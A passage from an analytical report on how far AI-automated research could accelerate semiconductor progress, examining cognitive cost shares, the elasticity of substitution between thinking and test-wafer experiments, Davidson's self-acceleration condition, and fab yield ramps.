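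*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), uses a cognitive share of 70%, also for research overall. This is close to the 68% of research spending that goes to staff at American companies. The 70% would be too high as an average if much of that pay went to people doing physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less dramatic progress in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. American pharmaceutical companies spent 54% of their research money on people in 2022, only slightly less than the makers of chipmaking machinery. By this measure, toolmaking resembles drug development more than it resembles software.

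The three assumptions are therefore more consistent than they seem. The cognitive share is 70% in the two that cover research in general and 60% in the one that covers hardware. In the survey, the share of spending on people is also lower in hardware than across all industries, by 4 percentage points for chip companies and 11 for toolmakers. A forecaster who needs one number for the whole chip industry could reasonably use 60%, but it would be a poor choice for chip design alone, where the share may exceed 90%, or for a new lithography machine, where it could well be below half.

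### Shares of cost, tasks and time

A cost share depends on prices. If chip engineers' pay doubled and nothing else changed, the share of spending on people would rise from 64% to 78%, even though researchers would still need the same wafers.

A group's share of spending can differ greatly from its share of the work. Suppose a team has one engineer who costs $300,000 a year and two technicians who cost $75,000 each. The engineer works a third of the team's hours but receives two thirds of its pay. The *Takeoff speeds report* deliberately weights cognitive tasks by what people earn from them, which makes sense for measuring economic value. But an inexpensive task can hold up everything after it. A reliability test may cost less than a month of an engineer's time, but no manufacturer would ship the chips without it.

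In the estimate for a single full-run experiment at D2, waiting for the fab took between 73% and 97% of the calendar time, while identifiable physical costs are only 16% of the American chip industry's research spending. The first figure describes one experiment at one fab in the 1990s and the second describes a whole industry's budgets, but both can be correct, because wafers waiting in queues add no salary costs and engineers can work on something else in the meantime. Cutting the cost of the thinking to almost nothing would save a company most of its research budget but only a little of the time this experiment takes.

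Cost shares can also change when prices do, which matters a lot for forecasts about AI. Suppose a research programme spends $64 on cognitive labor for every $36 it spends on experiments, and AI makes cognitive labor a hundred times cheaper. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of thinking and gains nothing from more, research that cost $100 now costs $36.64. A fixed budget then buys 2.7 times as much research, and cognitive labor falls to less than 2% of spending. If researchers can instead replace experiments with thinking easily enough to keep the shares at 64 and 36, the budget buys about 19 times as much (100^0.64). Both cases start with the same cost shares, so a forecaster could not tell from those shares alone which result to expect, even if they were measured perfectly.

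## How well thinking can replace experiments

The gain in research output from automated thinking depends on how well thinking can make up for missing experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

Suppose a team developing a new process gets 100 test wafers a month, and the fab cuts that to 50. The team can try to compensate by planning each run more carefully, simulating more beforehand and analyzing the measurements more thoroughly. Suppose also that cognitive labor makes up 60% of its costs. If the team needs 59% more thinking to keep progressing at the old rate, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is 1. If it needs 84% more, the elasticity is about 0.7, and if it needs three times as much, the elasticity is 0.5. At 0.5, no amount of thinking could maintain the old rate of progress with fewer than 40 wafers a month.

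Economists can seldom observe a cut like this, so they usually work from prices. Formally, for a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs divided by the small percentage change in their relative price that caused it. If the price of an engineering hour halves and the price of wafers stays the same, a company with an elasticity of 0.5 uses 41% more engineering hours per wafer and spends 29% less on engineering per wafer. With an elasticity of 1, it uses twice as many hours per wafer and spends the same amount on them. With an elasticity of 2, it uses four times as many and spends twice as much. If a company spends a larger share of its money on an input that is getting cheaper, and nothing else has changed, an economist can therefore infer an elasticity above 1.

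### The formula and its ceiling

The usual formula assumes that the elasticity stays constant however lopsided the mix of inputs becomes:

Y = (sL^p + (1 − s)K^p)^(1/p), where p = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity

L is cognitive labor, K is experimental capacity and Y is the amount of research done in a year. All three are multiples of their levels today, so they start at 1. The weight s is the cognitive share at that starting point, probably about 0.6 for the American chip industry. The exponent p is negative when the elasticity is below 1 and positive when it is above 1.

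When the elasticity is exactly 1, p is zero and the formula is undefined, but as p approaches zero the formula approaches a simpler one that economists call *Cobb-Douglas*, Y = L^s × K^(1 − s). Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses this form for hardware research. If s is 0.6 and K stays fixed, every tenfold increase in cognitive labor multiplies research by about four, with no ceiling.

Below 1 there is always a ceiling, and the arithmetic is easiest at 0.5, where p is −1. With s = 0.6 and K = 1, the formula becomes

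Y = 1 / (0.6/L + 0.4)

Ten times as much cognitive labor gives 1/0.46, or 2.2 times as much research. A thousand times as much gives 1/0.4006, which is just under 2.5. The term 0.6/L shrinks towards zero, so Y can never exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5. The same thing happens at any negative p, because L^p shrinks towards zero as L grows, and what remains is

ceiling = (1 − s)^(1/p)

The table gives the ceiling for several cognitive shares. Research on a new chipmaking machine might have a share of 0.4, and chip design might have a share of 0.9.

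| Cognitive share (s) | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 39 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 123 | 17 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 215 | 10 |

These numbers are ceilings on the pace of research. A ceiling of 8.5 means that a company could do at most 8.5 years' worth of today's research each year, indefinitely. Because the company would still have only today's supply of wafers, masks and tools, it also means that the best possible research staff could learn 8.5 times as much from them as people do now. Doubling the experimental capacity doubles the ceiling.

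The column for 0.5 is closely related to the serial time limit, under which a project that spends 40% of its time waiting for wafers can go at most 2.5 times as fast. When the elasticity is 0.5, the formula above becomes Amdahl's law if shares of time replace shares of cost. An elasticity of 0.5 therefore describes researchers who alternate between thinking and waiting for experiments, and who need just as many experiments however well they think. The elasticity is higher only if extra thinking also reduces the number of experiments the project needs or lets more of them run at once.

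The ceiling also depends heavily on the cognitive share. In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson uses a share of 0.5 throughout and treats it as less important than the elasticity. But at an elasticity of 0.8, raising the share from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the ceiling from 16 to 123. Even if the elasticity were known exactly, knowing the share only to within 10 percentage points would leave the ceiling uncertain.

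### Estimates from research, factories and AI laboratories

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated the elasticity for all American research from 1968 to 2019. They measured output by patent applications, labor by hours worked by scientists, engineers, technicians and similar staff, and capital by a stock of past research investment that loses 15% of its value a year. They also used wages and the cost of capital to see how the mix of inputs responded to prices. In the two versions that fitted the data best, the elasticity was 0.76 and 0.79. It was about 0.6 when they measured output by productivity growth, and mostly between 0.5 and 0.8 when they counted only highly cited patents. They conclude that a shortage of research capital has been holding back American research, and that hiring more researchers would not necessarily fix this.

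This is weaker evidence that experiments limit progress than it first appears, because the "capital" in the study is not mainly laboratories and machines. Growiec and colleagues built their measure of capital from the US government's figures for investment in research and development, which count researchers' salaries as well as equipment. Their elasticity therefore describes how well today's researchers can replace accumulated past research of every kind, which is quite different from how well they can replace test wafers. They also suggest that AI algorithms may be the most promising kind of research capital, so an AI researcher might count as capital rather than labor in their accounts.

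The result also depends on assumptions about technology. Growiec and colleagues' preferred versions let the productivity of research capital rise and fall in a wave over the decades. Other assumptions fitted worse and gave elasticities from 0.74 to 2.53.

Data that follow one economy over time have a known weakness. If wages rise and companies buy more machines per worker, the higher wages may have caused the change, or the machines may have improved. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) avoids this problem by comparing factories in different places in the same year, using a census of more than 180,000 American manufacturing plants taken every five years. Wages differ persistently between areas, while a machine costs roughly the same everywhere, so plants in high-wage areas have a reason to use more machinery per worker. The size of the difference reveals the elasticity,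 which was between 0.3 and 0.5 within individual plants. For manufacturing as a whole it was between 0.5 and 0.7, because customers also switch to plants that need less labor.

The first version of the work, Oberfield and Raval (2014), put the figure for manufacturing at about 0.7. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, used this number to argue that AI software could not improve itself very far before it ran short of computing power. Oberfield and Raval's method is the most convincing of the three studies described here, but their subject is the least relevant. They measure how easily a factory can replace workers with machines, which is weak evidence of how easily an engineer can replace a test lot with thinking.

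Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied AI research, where the experiments are computer runs. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, yet its share of spending grew. This implies an elasticity of substitution well above 1, and they estimated it at 2.58.

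The same companies were also training larger and larger models. If an experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the newest model to be informative, then the price of a useful experiment rose faster than wages over the period. In that case, the companies were spending a growing share of their money on experiments even as experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, which implies an elasticity below 1. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for model size, their estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. Elasticities below zero are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. For a cognitive share of 0.6, a thousand times as much thinking would produce about 440 times as much research if the elasticity were 2.58, and no extra research if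 it were zero.

Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies divide computing between research and training, from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. This assumption practically fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive.

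The contrast between the two estimates still shows what to look for in chips. Chan and colleagues conclude that the little data available count against an explosion driven by software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it is unclear whether they do. There is less doubt in chip manufacturing, because an engineer cannot use a 28-nanometer line to find out how a 2-nanometer transistor behaves. A full run takes about 120 days at 2 nanometers, up from about 40 at 28 nanometers. Full-run experiments at the frontier have become slower with each generation, so the second way of analysing the AI laboratories is the better analogy, although this does not make the estimate of −0.10 more trustworthy.

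None of these studies measures chip research specifically. One covers all American research, another covers computing, and the third covers the production of goods. Chip research probably has no single elasticity, because designers, process engineers and toolmakers rely on experiments to very different degrees.

### Which reasons for optimism apply to wafers

According to Forethought, economic estimates of the elasticity between labor and capital range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Davidson thinks the value for AI research is probably higher, between 0.83 and 1. Several of his many reasons depend on the experiments being run on computers.

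When an AI company makes its algorithms twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same computers. Progress in AI software therefore adds to both inputs, so the sceptics are wrong to assume that one of them stays fixed. Progress in chips doesn't increase the number of wafer experiments in this way. A faster processor speeds up simulation and the analysis of defect images, but it doesn't shorten a wafer's time in the furnace, and more advanced wafers usually go through more steps.

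Davidson also argues that thinking could in principle replace computing completely, since enough AI systems could work through the arithmetic of a computer experiment themselves. Nobody would do this in practice, but it shows that a strict ceiling cannot be right for AI research in the extreme. The argument does not work for silicon. A calculation can replace a test wafer only if it includes everything that affects the result, and engineers process test wafers largely because they don't know everything that does.

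Davidson's point about ability applies much better. Economic studies compare companies with more or fewer workers, whereas AI systems may also be cleverer and quicker than the researchers they replace. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one. Cleverness should help in a fab too. When test lots are noisy, a team that starts with better ideas adopts far fewer harmful changes with the same number of wafers. Speed helps less, because quick thinkers wait as long for a lot as slow ones. If fab managers also expected a sixfold gain from better staff alone, an elasticity of 0.5 would be too low for fabs, because it limits the gain to 2.5 times when the cognitive share is 0.6.

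This kind of reasoning, which infers the elasticity from the ceiling, is important to Davidson's case. He finds it implausible that unlimited, maximally intelligent researchers would speed up AI progress less than tenfold on today's computers, and he doubts any figure below thirtyfold. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, design better ones and optimise every part of the system. He concedes that most of these methods have no clear counterpart in a washing-machine factory.

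Chip research falls somewhere between the two. Short loops are small experiments, and a fab can abandon a lot when an early measurement looks bad. In a 30-layer process, measuring a change's effect right after its own layer can cut the noise by a factor of 5.5. The same precision then takes one thirtieth of the wafers, so a comparison that needed 60 wafers per treatment needs two. A thirtyfold gain is therefore conceivable for such questions, if engineers know which property to measure. But it is hard to see where such a gain would come from when the fault shows up only in finished chips, or in one chip out of 10,000.

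Thinking may also replace experiments more easily as time passes. Labor and capital replace each other more easily over decades than over a year. Davidson cites the economist Chad Jones's explanation that companies eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson adds that AI researchers might reorganise software research within days or weeks. A fab would probably adapt more slowly, because getting more information from each wafer would require more sensors, new test structures and faster measuring machines, which somebody has to design, build and install. In Oberfield and Raval's model, when technology adapts to prices, an elasticity that starts below 1 moves towards 1 but never passes it. If chip research follows the same pattern, the limit from experiments would be tightest in the first years after AI researchers arrive and would then loosen without disappearing.

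Davidson's remaining argument is that the constant-elasticity formula treats research as limited by its scarcest input, whereas AI companies can improve their systems in many ways and need only one that doesn't require large experiments. This is a fair point about computation per dollar, though it doesn't hold within a manufacturing process, where all 500 steps have to work. If test wafers become the scarce input, companies can put their AI researchers to work on circuit layouts, architecture and software tools instead. How much this helps depends on how much improvement is left in those areas, which the sections on chip architecture and AI chip designers discuss.

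### A thousand times as much thinking

Forecasts about AI researchers have to cover increases in cognitive labor of a hundredfold, a thousandfold or more. According to Forethought, the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of only about two in the studies behind most economic estimates. The data from Growiec and colleagues are typical. Research capital grew by 3.4% a year and research labor by 2.1%, so capital per researcher roughly doubled over half a century, whereas adding large numbers of AI researchers would reduce it.

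The table gives the amount of research the formula predicts when only cognitive labor grows, for a cognitive share of 0.6.

| Elasticity | 2 times the thinking | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.48 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 3.4 | 8.3 | 15 |
| 1 | 1.52 | 4.0 | 16 | 63 |

When cognitive labor doubles, the highest prediction is 6% above the lowest, too small a difference for any research manager to detect. When cognitive labor grows a thousandfold, the highest prediction is 25 times the lowest. Estimates based on prices are more sensitive, but they also rely on a formula that economists chose largely for mathematical convenience and that nobody has tested over anything like a thousandfold range.

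Davidson concludes that forecasters should take elasticities very close to 1 as seriously as the lower values in the literature. He also says that the choice of elasticity within his preferred range, 0.83 to 1, makes little difference until cognitive labor has grown by a factor of somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000. This seems to understate the difference, because with his own weights, a thousandfold increase in cognitive labor yields about 10 times as much research at 0.83 and 32 times as much at 1.

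The elasticity for large changes is also unknown, and could be higher or lower than for small ones. It could fall as researchers use up the easy ways of saving wafers. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about AI algorithms, noting that a program that already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast, however clever its programmers are. An experiment likewise contains a limited amount of information. Once researchers have planned a wafer lot perfectly and extracted everything from its measurements, thinking more about that lot doesn't help.

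Taken literally, an elasticity of 1 leads to strange conclusions for process research. With a cognitive share of 0.6, a fab could give up 999 of every 1,000 test wafers and make up for the loss with a hundred times as much thinking. A fab with 50 lots of 24 wafers in progress would be left with about one wafer, and its staff would have to learn as much from it as they used to learn from all 1,200. There must be a limit to how much thinking can get out of a given number of wafers, and the useful disagreement is about how high that limit is. An elasticity of 0.5 implies that perfect researchers could get only 2.5 times as much out of today's wafers as people do, which looks too low for any question that a well-chosen early measurement can answer.

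A value of about 0.7 or 0.8 seems a reasonable working assumption for process research as a whole, with lower values for work that requires full runs. This matches the estimate for American research in general, but the match is weak support because of what that study counts as capital. Even this narrow range puts the ceiling between 8.5 and 39 times today's pace.

To get better evidence, Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power, using AI labor in place of people to make this affordable. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A chip company could do either with engineers and wafers, and the section on learning more from fewer wafers covers small experiments of this kind. A survey about doubling would probably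 be of little use, because in the table, doubling the engineers multiplies progress by about 1.5 whatever the elasticity. A hundredfold increase would be much more informative, and AI labor makes it feasible for the first time. If two teams got the same wafers and one had a hundred times as much analysis, learning 2.5 times as much would imply an elasticity of around 0.5, and learning 16 times as much would imply 1.

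## What returns remain when only cognitive labor grows

AI-driven chip research keeps speeding itself up only while effective returns stay above 1. Effective returns depend on the returns parameter, the cognitive share, and the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. The arithmetic is simplest when the elasticity is 1, the value Davidson assumes for hardware research in the *Takeoff speeds report*.

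### Davidson's condition

Davidson's equation gives physical capital an exponent of a = 0.3:

research per year = L^(1 − a) × K^a

As before, L is cognitive labor and K is experimental capacity.

Now suppose AI does all the cognitive labor and K stays fixed. With a fixed budget and unchanged software, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to computation per dollar, which is proportional to R^r, where R is cumulative research. Putting R^r in place of L makes research per year proportional to R^(r(1 − a)). As in the example with 1,000 AI researchers, progress speeds up only if each doubling of R more than doubles research per year, so the condition for self-acceleration is

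r(1 − a) > 1

The left-hand side is the effective returns, and 1 − a is the cognitive share.

Davidson estimates r by dividing the growth rate of computation per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative research spending. For graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, these rates were 28% and 5.4% a year between 2006 and 2022, so r is about 5.2. Each doubling of cumulative research spending therefore came with a 37-fold (2^5.2) improvement in computation per dollar.

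With Davidson's weights, effective returns are 3.6. They fall to 3.1 with a cognitive share of 60%, and to 2.1 with a share of 40%, which might describe a new chipmaking machine. The condition holds for any cognitive share above 1/5.2, or about 19%. For chips in general, Davidson finds an r of 7.1 between 1970 and 2008 and 4.3 between 2008 and 2018, which would put the minimum share at 14% and 23%, respectively. If the elasticity is 1, cognitive shares of 50% and 70% both easily meet the condition.

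The estimate of r is less certain than the wide margin suggests. Davidson attributes every improvement in computation per dollar to research, although larger factories and longer production experience probably also made chips cheaper. The estimate also depends on which companies' research is counted. Nvidia's research spending grew by about 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. If that were the relevant input for GPUs, r would be only 2 and the minimum share would be 50%. But GPUs also depend on research at suppliers such as TSMC, where spending grew by 4 to 5% a year, so the true value of r is probably between 2 and 5.2.

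Effective returns of 3.1 are also less explosive than they sound, because they describe doublings of cumulative research, and each of those contains 5.2 doublings of computation per dollar. With r = 5.2 and a cognitive share of 0.6, each doubling of computation per dollar takes about 75% as long as the one before. If research needed no experiments, each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before. Davidson points out that with any diminishing returns, a doubling must take more than half as long as the previous one.

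### From 5 to 3 to 6 to 4

In their note on three feedback loops, Davidson and colleagues estimate the strength of the chip technology loop in four steps.

| What the estimate includes | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in all research inputs | 5 | The GPU estimate, rounded |
| Growth in cognitive labor only | 3 | An assumed cognitive share of 60% |
| More capable AI, trained on the better chips | 6 | An estimate of the gains from larger training runs |
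| Fewer easy improvements left to find | 4 | A judgement |

Multiplying r by the cognitive share lowers it from 5 to 3. This adjustment is exact only if the elasticity is 1 or the increase in cognitive labor is small.

The figure rises from 3 to 6 when it includes gains in AI capability. A company with twice as much computing power can run twice as many AI researchers and can also train better ones. Davidson and colleagues estimate that doubling the size of a training run at least doubles the useful output from each calculation the finished system performs. Doubling computation per dollar then doubles cognitive labor twice. Counting both doublings is legitimate, because the loop accelerates if cognitive labor more than doubles with each doubling of research, whether the gain comes from more AI researchers or better ones. But effective returns as defined here exclude gains in AI capability,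 so they are still 3.

The evidence for the size of this gain is thin. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* cites an experiment on the board game Hex in which a system trained with ten times as much computing needed only a fifteenth as much computing per game to reach the same standard of play. Davidson calls this a toy environment. More capable AI researchers would presumably plan better wafer experiments too, but nobody has measured how much better.

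The step from 6 to 4 lowers r itself, so it doesn't double-count the formula's assumption that each improvement takes more research than the last. A cut of a third is plausible because r fell by about 40% between the periods 1970–2008 and 2008–2018. Davidson and colleagues also make an unquantified allowance for physical limits and still expect a value comfortably above 1. Yet they give only about a 65% probability that the chip technology loop can accelerate by itself, leaving aside any human decision to slow it down. Without the gain in AI capability, the same steps would end at 2.

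A larger problem is their definition of chip technology, which covers "all the cognitive research and design work" at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. They call chip technology virtual and conclude that better AI leads to it straightforwardly, whereas their chip production loop needs robots and factories. Test wafers fit neither category, because they are physical but are made to improve chips rather than to supply more of them. The calculation's starting value of 5 comes from decades in which companies paid for both thinking and experiments, so it does not describe virtual work alone. Multiplying by 0.6 adjusts for the experiments, but it assumes that their weight stays at 40% however scarce they become relative to thinking.

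### When experiments stay fixed

If thinking and experiments are complements, that weight does not stay at 40%. With the constant-elasticity formula and fixed experimental capacity, 1% more cognitive labor raises research by w%, where

w = sL^p / (sL^p + 1 − s)

and effective returns are r × w. At the start, L is 1 and w equals the cognitive share, s. As L grows, L^p shrinks, so w falls towards zero.

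If the elasticity of substitution is 0.7, p is about −0.43. With s = 0.6, a hundredfold increase in cognitive labor lowers L^p to 0.139, so its weight, w, is 0.083/0.483, or about 17%. Multiplying w by 5.2 gives effective returns of about 0.9.

| Cognitive labor, compared with today | Weight of cognitive labor (w) | Effective returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 53% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 36% | 1.9 |
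| 73 | 19% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 17% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 7% | 0.4 |

Davidson's minimum share of 19% also applies here, but research starts above it and later falls below it. An industry can start with three times the required returns and still drop below the requirement simply by adding researchers.

How soon this happens depends heavily on the elasticity and the cognitive share. The next table shows the factor by which cognitive labor can grow before effective returns fall to 1, again with r = 5.2.

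| Cognitive share | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 11 | 61 |
| 0.6 | 6.3 | 73 | 1,600 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 4,800 | 2 million |

For elasticities of 0.7 to 0.8, which seem reasonable for process research, the strength of the loop falls to 1 after cognitive labor grows by a factor of 73 to 1,600. Chip design has far more room than toolmaking in every column. Starting from Davidson and colleagues' final value of 4 instead of 3.1 does not change the results much. With a share of 0.6 and an elasticity of 0.7, the strength still falls to 1 after about a 150-fold increase in cognitive labor.

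Automation could bring such an increase almost at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single AI company could go from thousands of researchers to millions of AI researchers, an increase of about a thousandfold. If chip research got a similar increase with no extra wafers, its effective returns would be about 0.4 from the first day. The pace of research would jump sharply and then gradually slow, with no period of self-acceleration.

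The speedup could still be large. With an elasticity of 0.7 and a cognitive share of 0.6, a thousandfold increase in cognitive labor makes research 7.1 times as fast. Computation per dollar has recently doubled about every three years, so at first it would double about every five months. Cumulative research would double in about three years, raising computation per dollar 37-fold, a gain that would take about 16 years at the recent pace. By then the doubling time would have lengthened to about nine months. Even this estimate is probably too fast, because a full run takes 120 days and only nine can be completed in sequence in three years.

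With an elasticity of 1, the same thousandfold increase would make research 63 times as fast at first, and faster still as chips improved. Chips would become 37 times better in seven weeks, which is impossible because a wafer started at the outset would still be less than halfway through the fab. Davidson's condition may be a good guide to the effect of doubling the number of researchers, but it cannot describe the effect of a sudden thousandfold increase.

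Even without any limit from wafers, effective returns could fall if each doubling of researchers speeds up progress less than the one before. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that the standard growth models let research be divided among any number of researchers, so doubling their number speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. The author finds this implausible but still thinks a technological explosion is likely. Davidson's r already includes the duplicated effort that came with past growth, but chip research spending grew by at most about 10% a year over the period he studied, so that experience is weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold jump.

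AI progress as a whole could still accelerate if effective returns were below 1. Davidson and colleagues add the strengths of the separate loops together and require only that the total exceed 1. If software research had a strength of 0.8, chip research would need to contribute just over 0.2. They estimate a probability of about 75% that the two loops together can accelerate. However, adding the loops overstates their combined strength if experiments are scarce. Better software increases the number of AI researchers working on chips but not the supply of wafers, so a hundredfold gain in software efficiency alone would lower the effective returns of chip research from 3.1 to 0.9.

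### If experimental capacity keeps pace

In the constant-elasticity formula, w depends on the ratio of cognitive labor to experimental capacity, so if both grow a hundredfold, w stays at 60% and effective returns stay at 3.1.

Experimental capacity does not have to grow as much as cognitive labor to keep effective returns above 1. In the worked example, returns stay above 1 as long as cognitive labor has grown less than 73 times as much as experimental capacity. After a thousandfold increase in cognitive labor, a 14-fold increase in wafers, masks, tools and measurement time would bring returns back to 1.

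A 14-fold increase could take a long time. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson guesses that human labor and other conventional inputs to hardware research could grow by about 17% a year if governments and companies tried very hard, and he would be surprised by more than 35%. The increase would take about 15 years at 17% and more than seven at 35%. His guesses draw on cases such as American defence research in the 1950s, so they are only a rough guide to how fast the supply of test wafers could grow, and a manufacturer could also take wafers from production.

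The growth of experimental capacity also sets the long-run pace of progress. Once thinking is so abundant that more of it adds almost nothing, research per year grows only as fast as capacity, and computation per dollar eventually grows r times as fast. If capacity grew by 4% a year, as real spending on chip research did between 2000 and 2020, computation per dollar would grow by about 21% a year and double every 3.3 years. After the initial jump faded, chips would improve roughly as fast as they do now. If capacity grew by 17% a year, computation per dollar would double about every nine months.

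### From a better design to a large stock of better chips

The condition for self-acceleration assumes that an improvement in chips immediately produces more AI researchers. In practice, getting from tape-out to commercial yield takes about a year, and even then the new chips are a small share of those in use.

Suppose a company spends the same amount on chips every year and keeps each chip for four years. A new generation then arrives that does twice as much computation per dollar. After one year of purchases, a quarter of the company's chips are new and its total computing power is up by 25%, and after four years its computing power has doubled.

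The delay is shorter when the industry is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, about 70% of the supply is less than a year old, so a better design makes up most of the supply within a year of reaching volume production. If spending on chips levelled off, the delay would lengthen.

Forecasters model parts of this. Davidson separates the yearly production of computing power from the total stock and finds that doing so makes AI's takeoff slightly slower. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, hardware research makes only newly bought computing power cheaper, while software research improves old and new alike. *GATE* also makes very fast expansion disproportionately expensive because of supply chain bottlenecks. But its equations put better designs into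 new purchases at once, so they don't include the year of raising yields as a separate delay.

Another lag arises because a few years of extra research spending add little to the total from many decades, so computation per dollar responds slowly. Davidson calculates that if yearly spending on hardware research suddenly began to grow at 17% instead of about 5%, computation per dollar would take more than ten years to start growing at the matching rate. AI researchers would shorten this lag considerably by causing a sudden jump in the amount of research.

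These delays don't change effective returns, but they lengthen each trip around the loop, and Ord identifies the time per trip as the limit on runaway growth. Proportionally, the effect is largest when experiments matter least. If the AI researchers had none of the better chips, the 37-fold improvement would take more than four months instead of seven weeks with an elasticity of 1, and 3.2 years instead of 2.9 with an elasticity of 0.7. The second difference is small because extra AI researchers could do so little with the same wafers.

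### How recent models treat experiments

None of the main economic models of 2025 and 2026 includes test wafers as a separate input to chip research.

In *GATE*, hardware progress depends on total research spending and on how good the hardware already is. Epoch AI chose total spending to keep the model simple. This spending implicitly covers experiments as well as salaries, so extra thinking alone cannot cause explosive progress in hardware. But the equation cannot represent a research programme with a thousand times as much thinking and the same number of wafers, which is what automating the researchers would create.

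Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, make a different choice. In their model, labor is the only input to hardware research, and AI replaces people in a fraction f of the tasks. They do give capital a small role in research, with an exponent of 0.1, in the general growth model they start from, but they leave it out of the version with software and hardware. Growth becomes explosive when

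0.5 × f(general research) + f(production) + f(software research) + 5 × f(hardware research) > 1

If AI automated only hardware research, it would need to take over more than 20% of the tasks. Davidson's minimum cognitive share is almost the same because both are 1 divided by an r of about 5. One could include experiments by treating them as tasks that AI can never perform. If they make up 40% of the work, f for hardware research cannot exceed 0.6, and its contribution is at most 3, the second value in the calculation from 5 to 4. This still assumes an elasticity of 1.

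The finished paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), gives more attention to bottlenecks than the 2025 slides. It simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. With the 2025 coefficients, the left-hand side of the condition would be about 1.3 in such an economy, and just above 1 without any contribution from hardware. The slides also give a lower estimate of the returns to software research, 0.825, based on a chess program. With that value the left-hand side is 1.15, of which hardware contributes 0.25, so losing about three fifths of the hardware contribution would be enough to prevent explosive growth.

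Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. This is a good argument when the bottleneck is a task that people still do and AI could learn, but it is less convincing when a wafer has to spend weeks in a fab, because automating other tasks does not shorten that time.

Cunningham and colleagues focus on AI software and don't model chip research as a separate activity. Their basic models hold computing power fixed, and a later version lets economic growth pay for more of it. They allow for a pattern like the one in the worked example, which they call a growth spurt. AI speeds up the parts of research it is good at until the other parts limit overall progress. The acceleration then ends unless AI starts to improve those parts too.

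They also suggest measuring directly how much research speeds up as AI improves, which avoids arguments about formulas. For AI software, they estimate that a one-point rise on a standard index of AI capability now makes research about 9% more productive, and that self-sustaining acceleration would require at least 15%. They call this a rough calculation and think the gain has been rising. For a process team with a fixed supply of wafers and an r of 5.2, effective returns are above 1 only if doubling cognitive labor speeds up learning by at least 14%.

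## What failed production ramps show

During a *production ramp*, a fab takes a new process from small test batches to full volume. A failed ramp can cost a company billions, so the company usually assigns all the engineers it can find to fix it. Failed ramps are therefore useful evidence on whether more thinking makes a process team learn faster, although companies publish few details about them.

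### How a fab raises its yield

Yield depends heavily on *defect density*, the number of fatal flaws per square centimetre of wafer. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, gives a simple formula for the case where flaws land at random and a single one ruins a chip:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the defect density and A is the chip area. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 61% of one-square-centimetre chips work, but only 2% of chips eight times as large, which is about the size of the biggest AI processors. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yields are 90% and 45%. Real defects tend to cluster and leave other chips clean, so the formula underestimates the yield of large chips.

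Other losses, called *systematic* losses, follow a pattern. Chips may fail in a ring around the edge of every wafer, or only on wafers that went through a particular machine. Leachman and a colleague surveyed five chip companies in 2002 and 2003, and found that systematic losses were larger than random ones in eight of the eleven chips with published figures.

Engineers use patterns in the failures to find the cause. They map the dead chips on each wafer, then check whether the bad wafers shared a machine or waited too long before the same step. They may cut open a failed chip to confirm the cause. Apart from the cutting, these are natural experiments, which AI could analyze in large numbers.

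More analysis helps less when one problem hides another. At the companies Leachman surveyed, transistor faults hid wiring faults that had been there from the start. Engineers had to fix the transistors and process new wafers before they could see the wiring faults clearly. Inspection machines also limited what engineers found, because they detected stray particles more readily than misshapen structures. One company admitted that it worked on the problems it could see.

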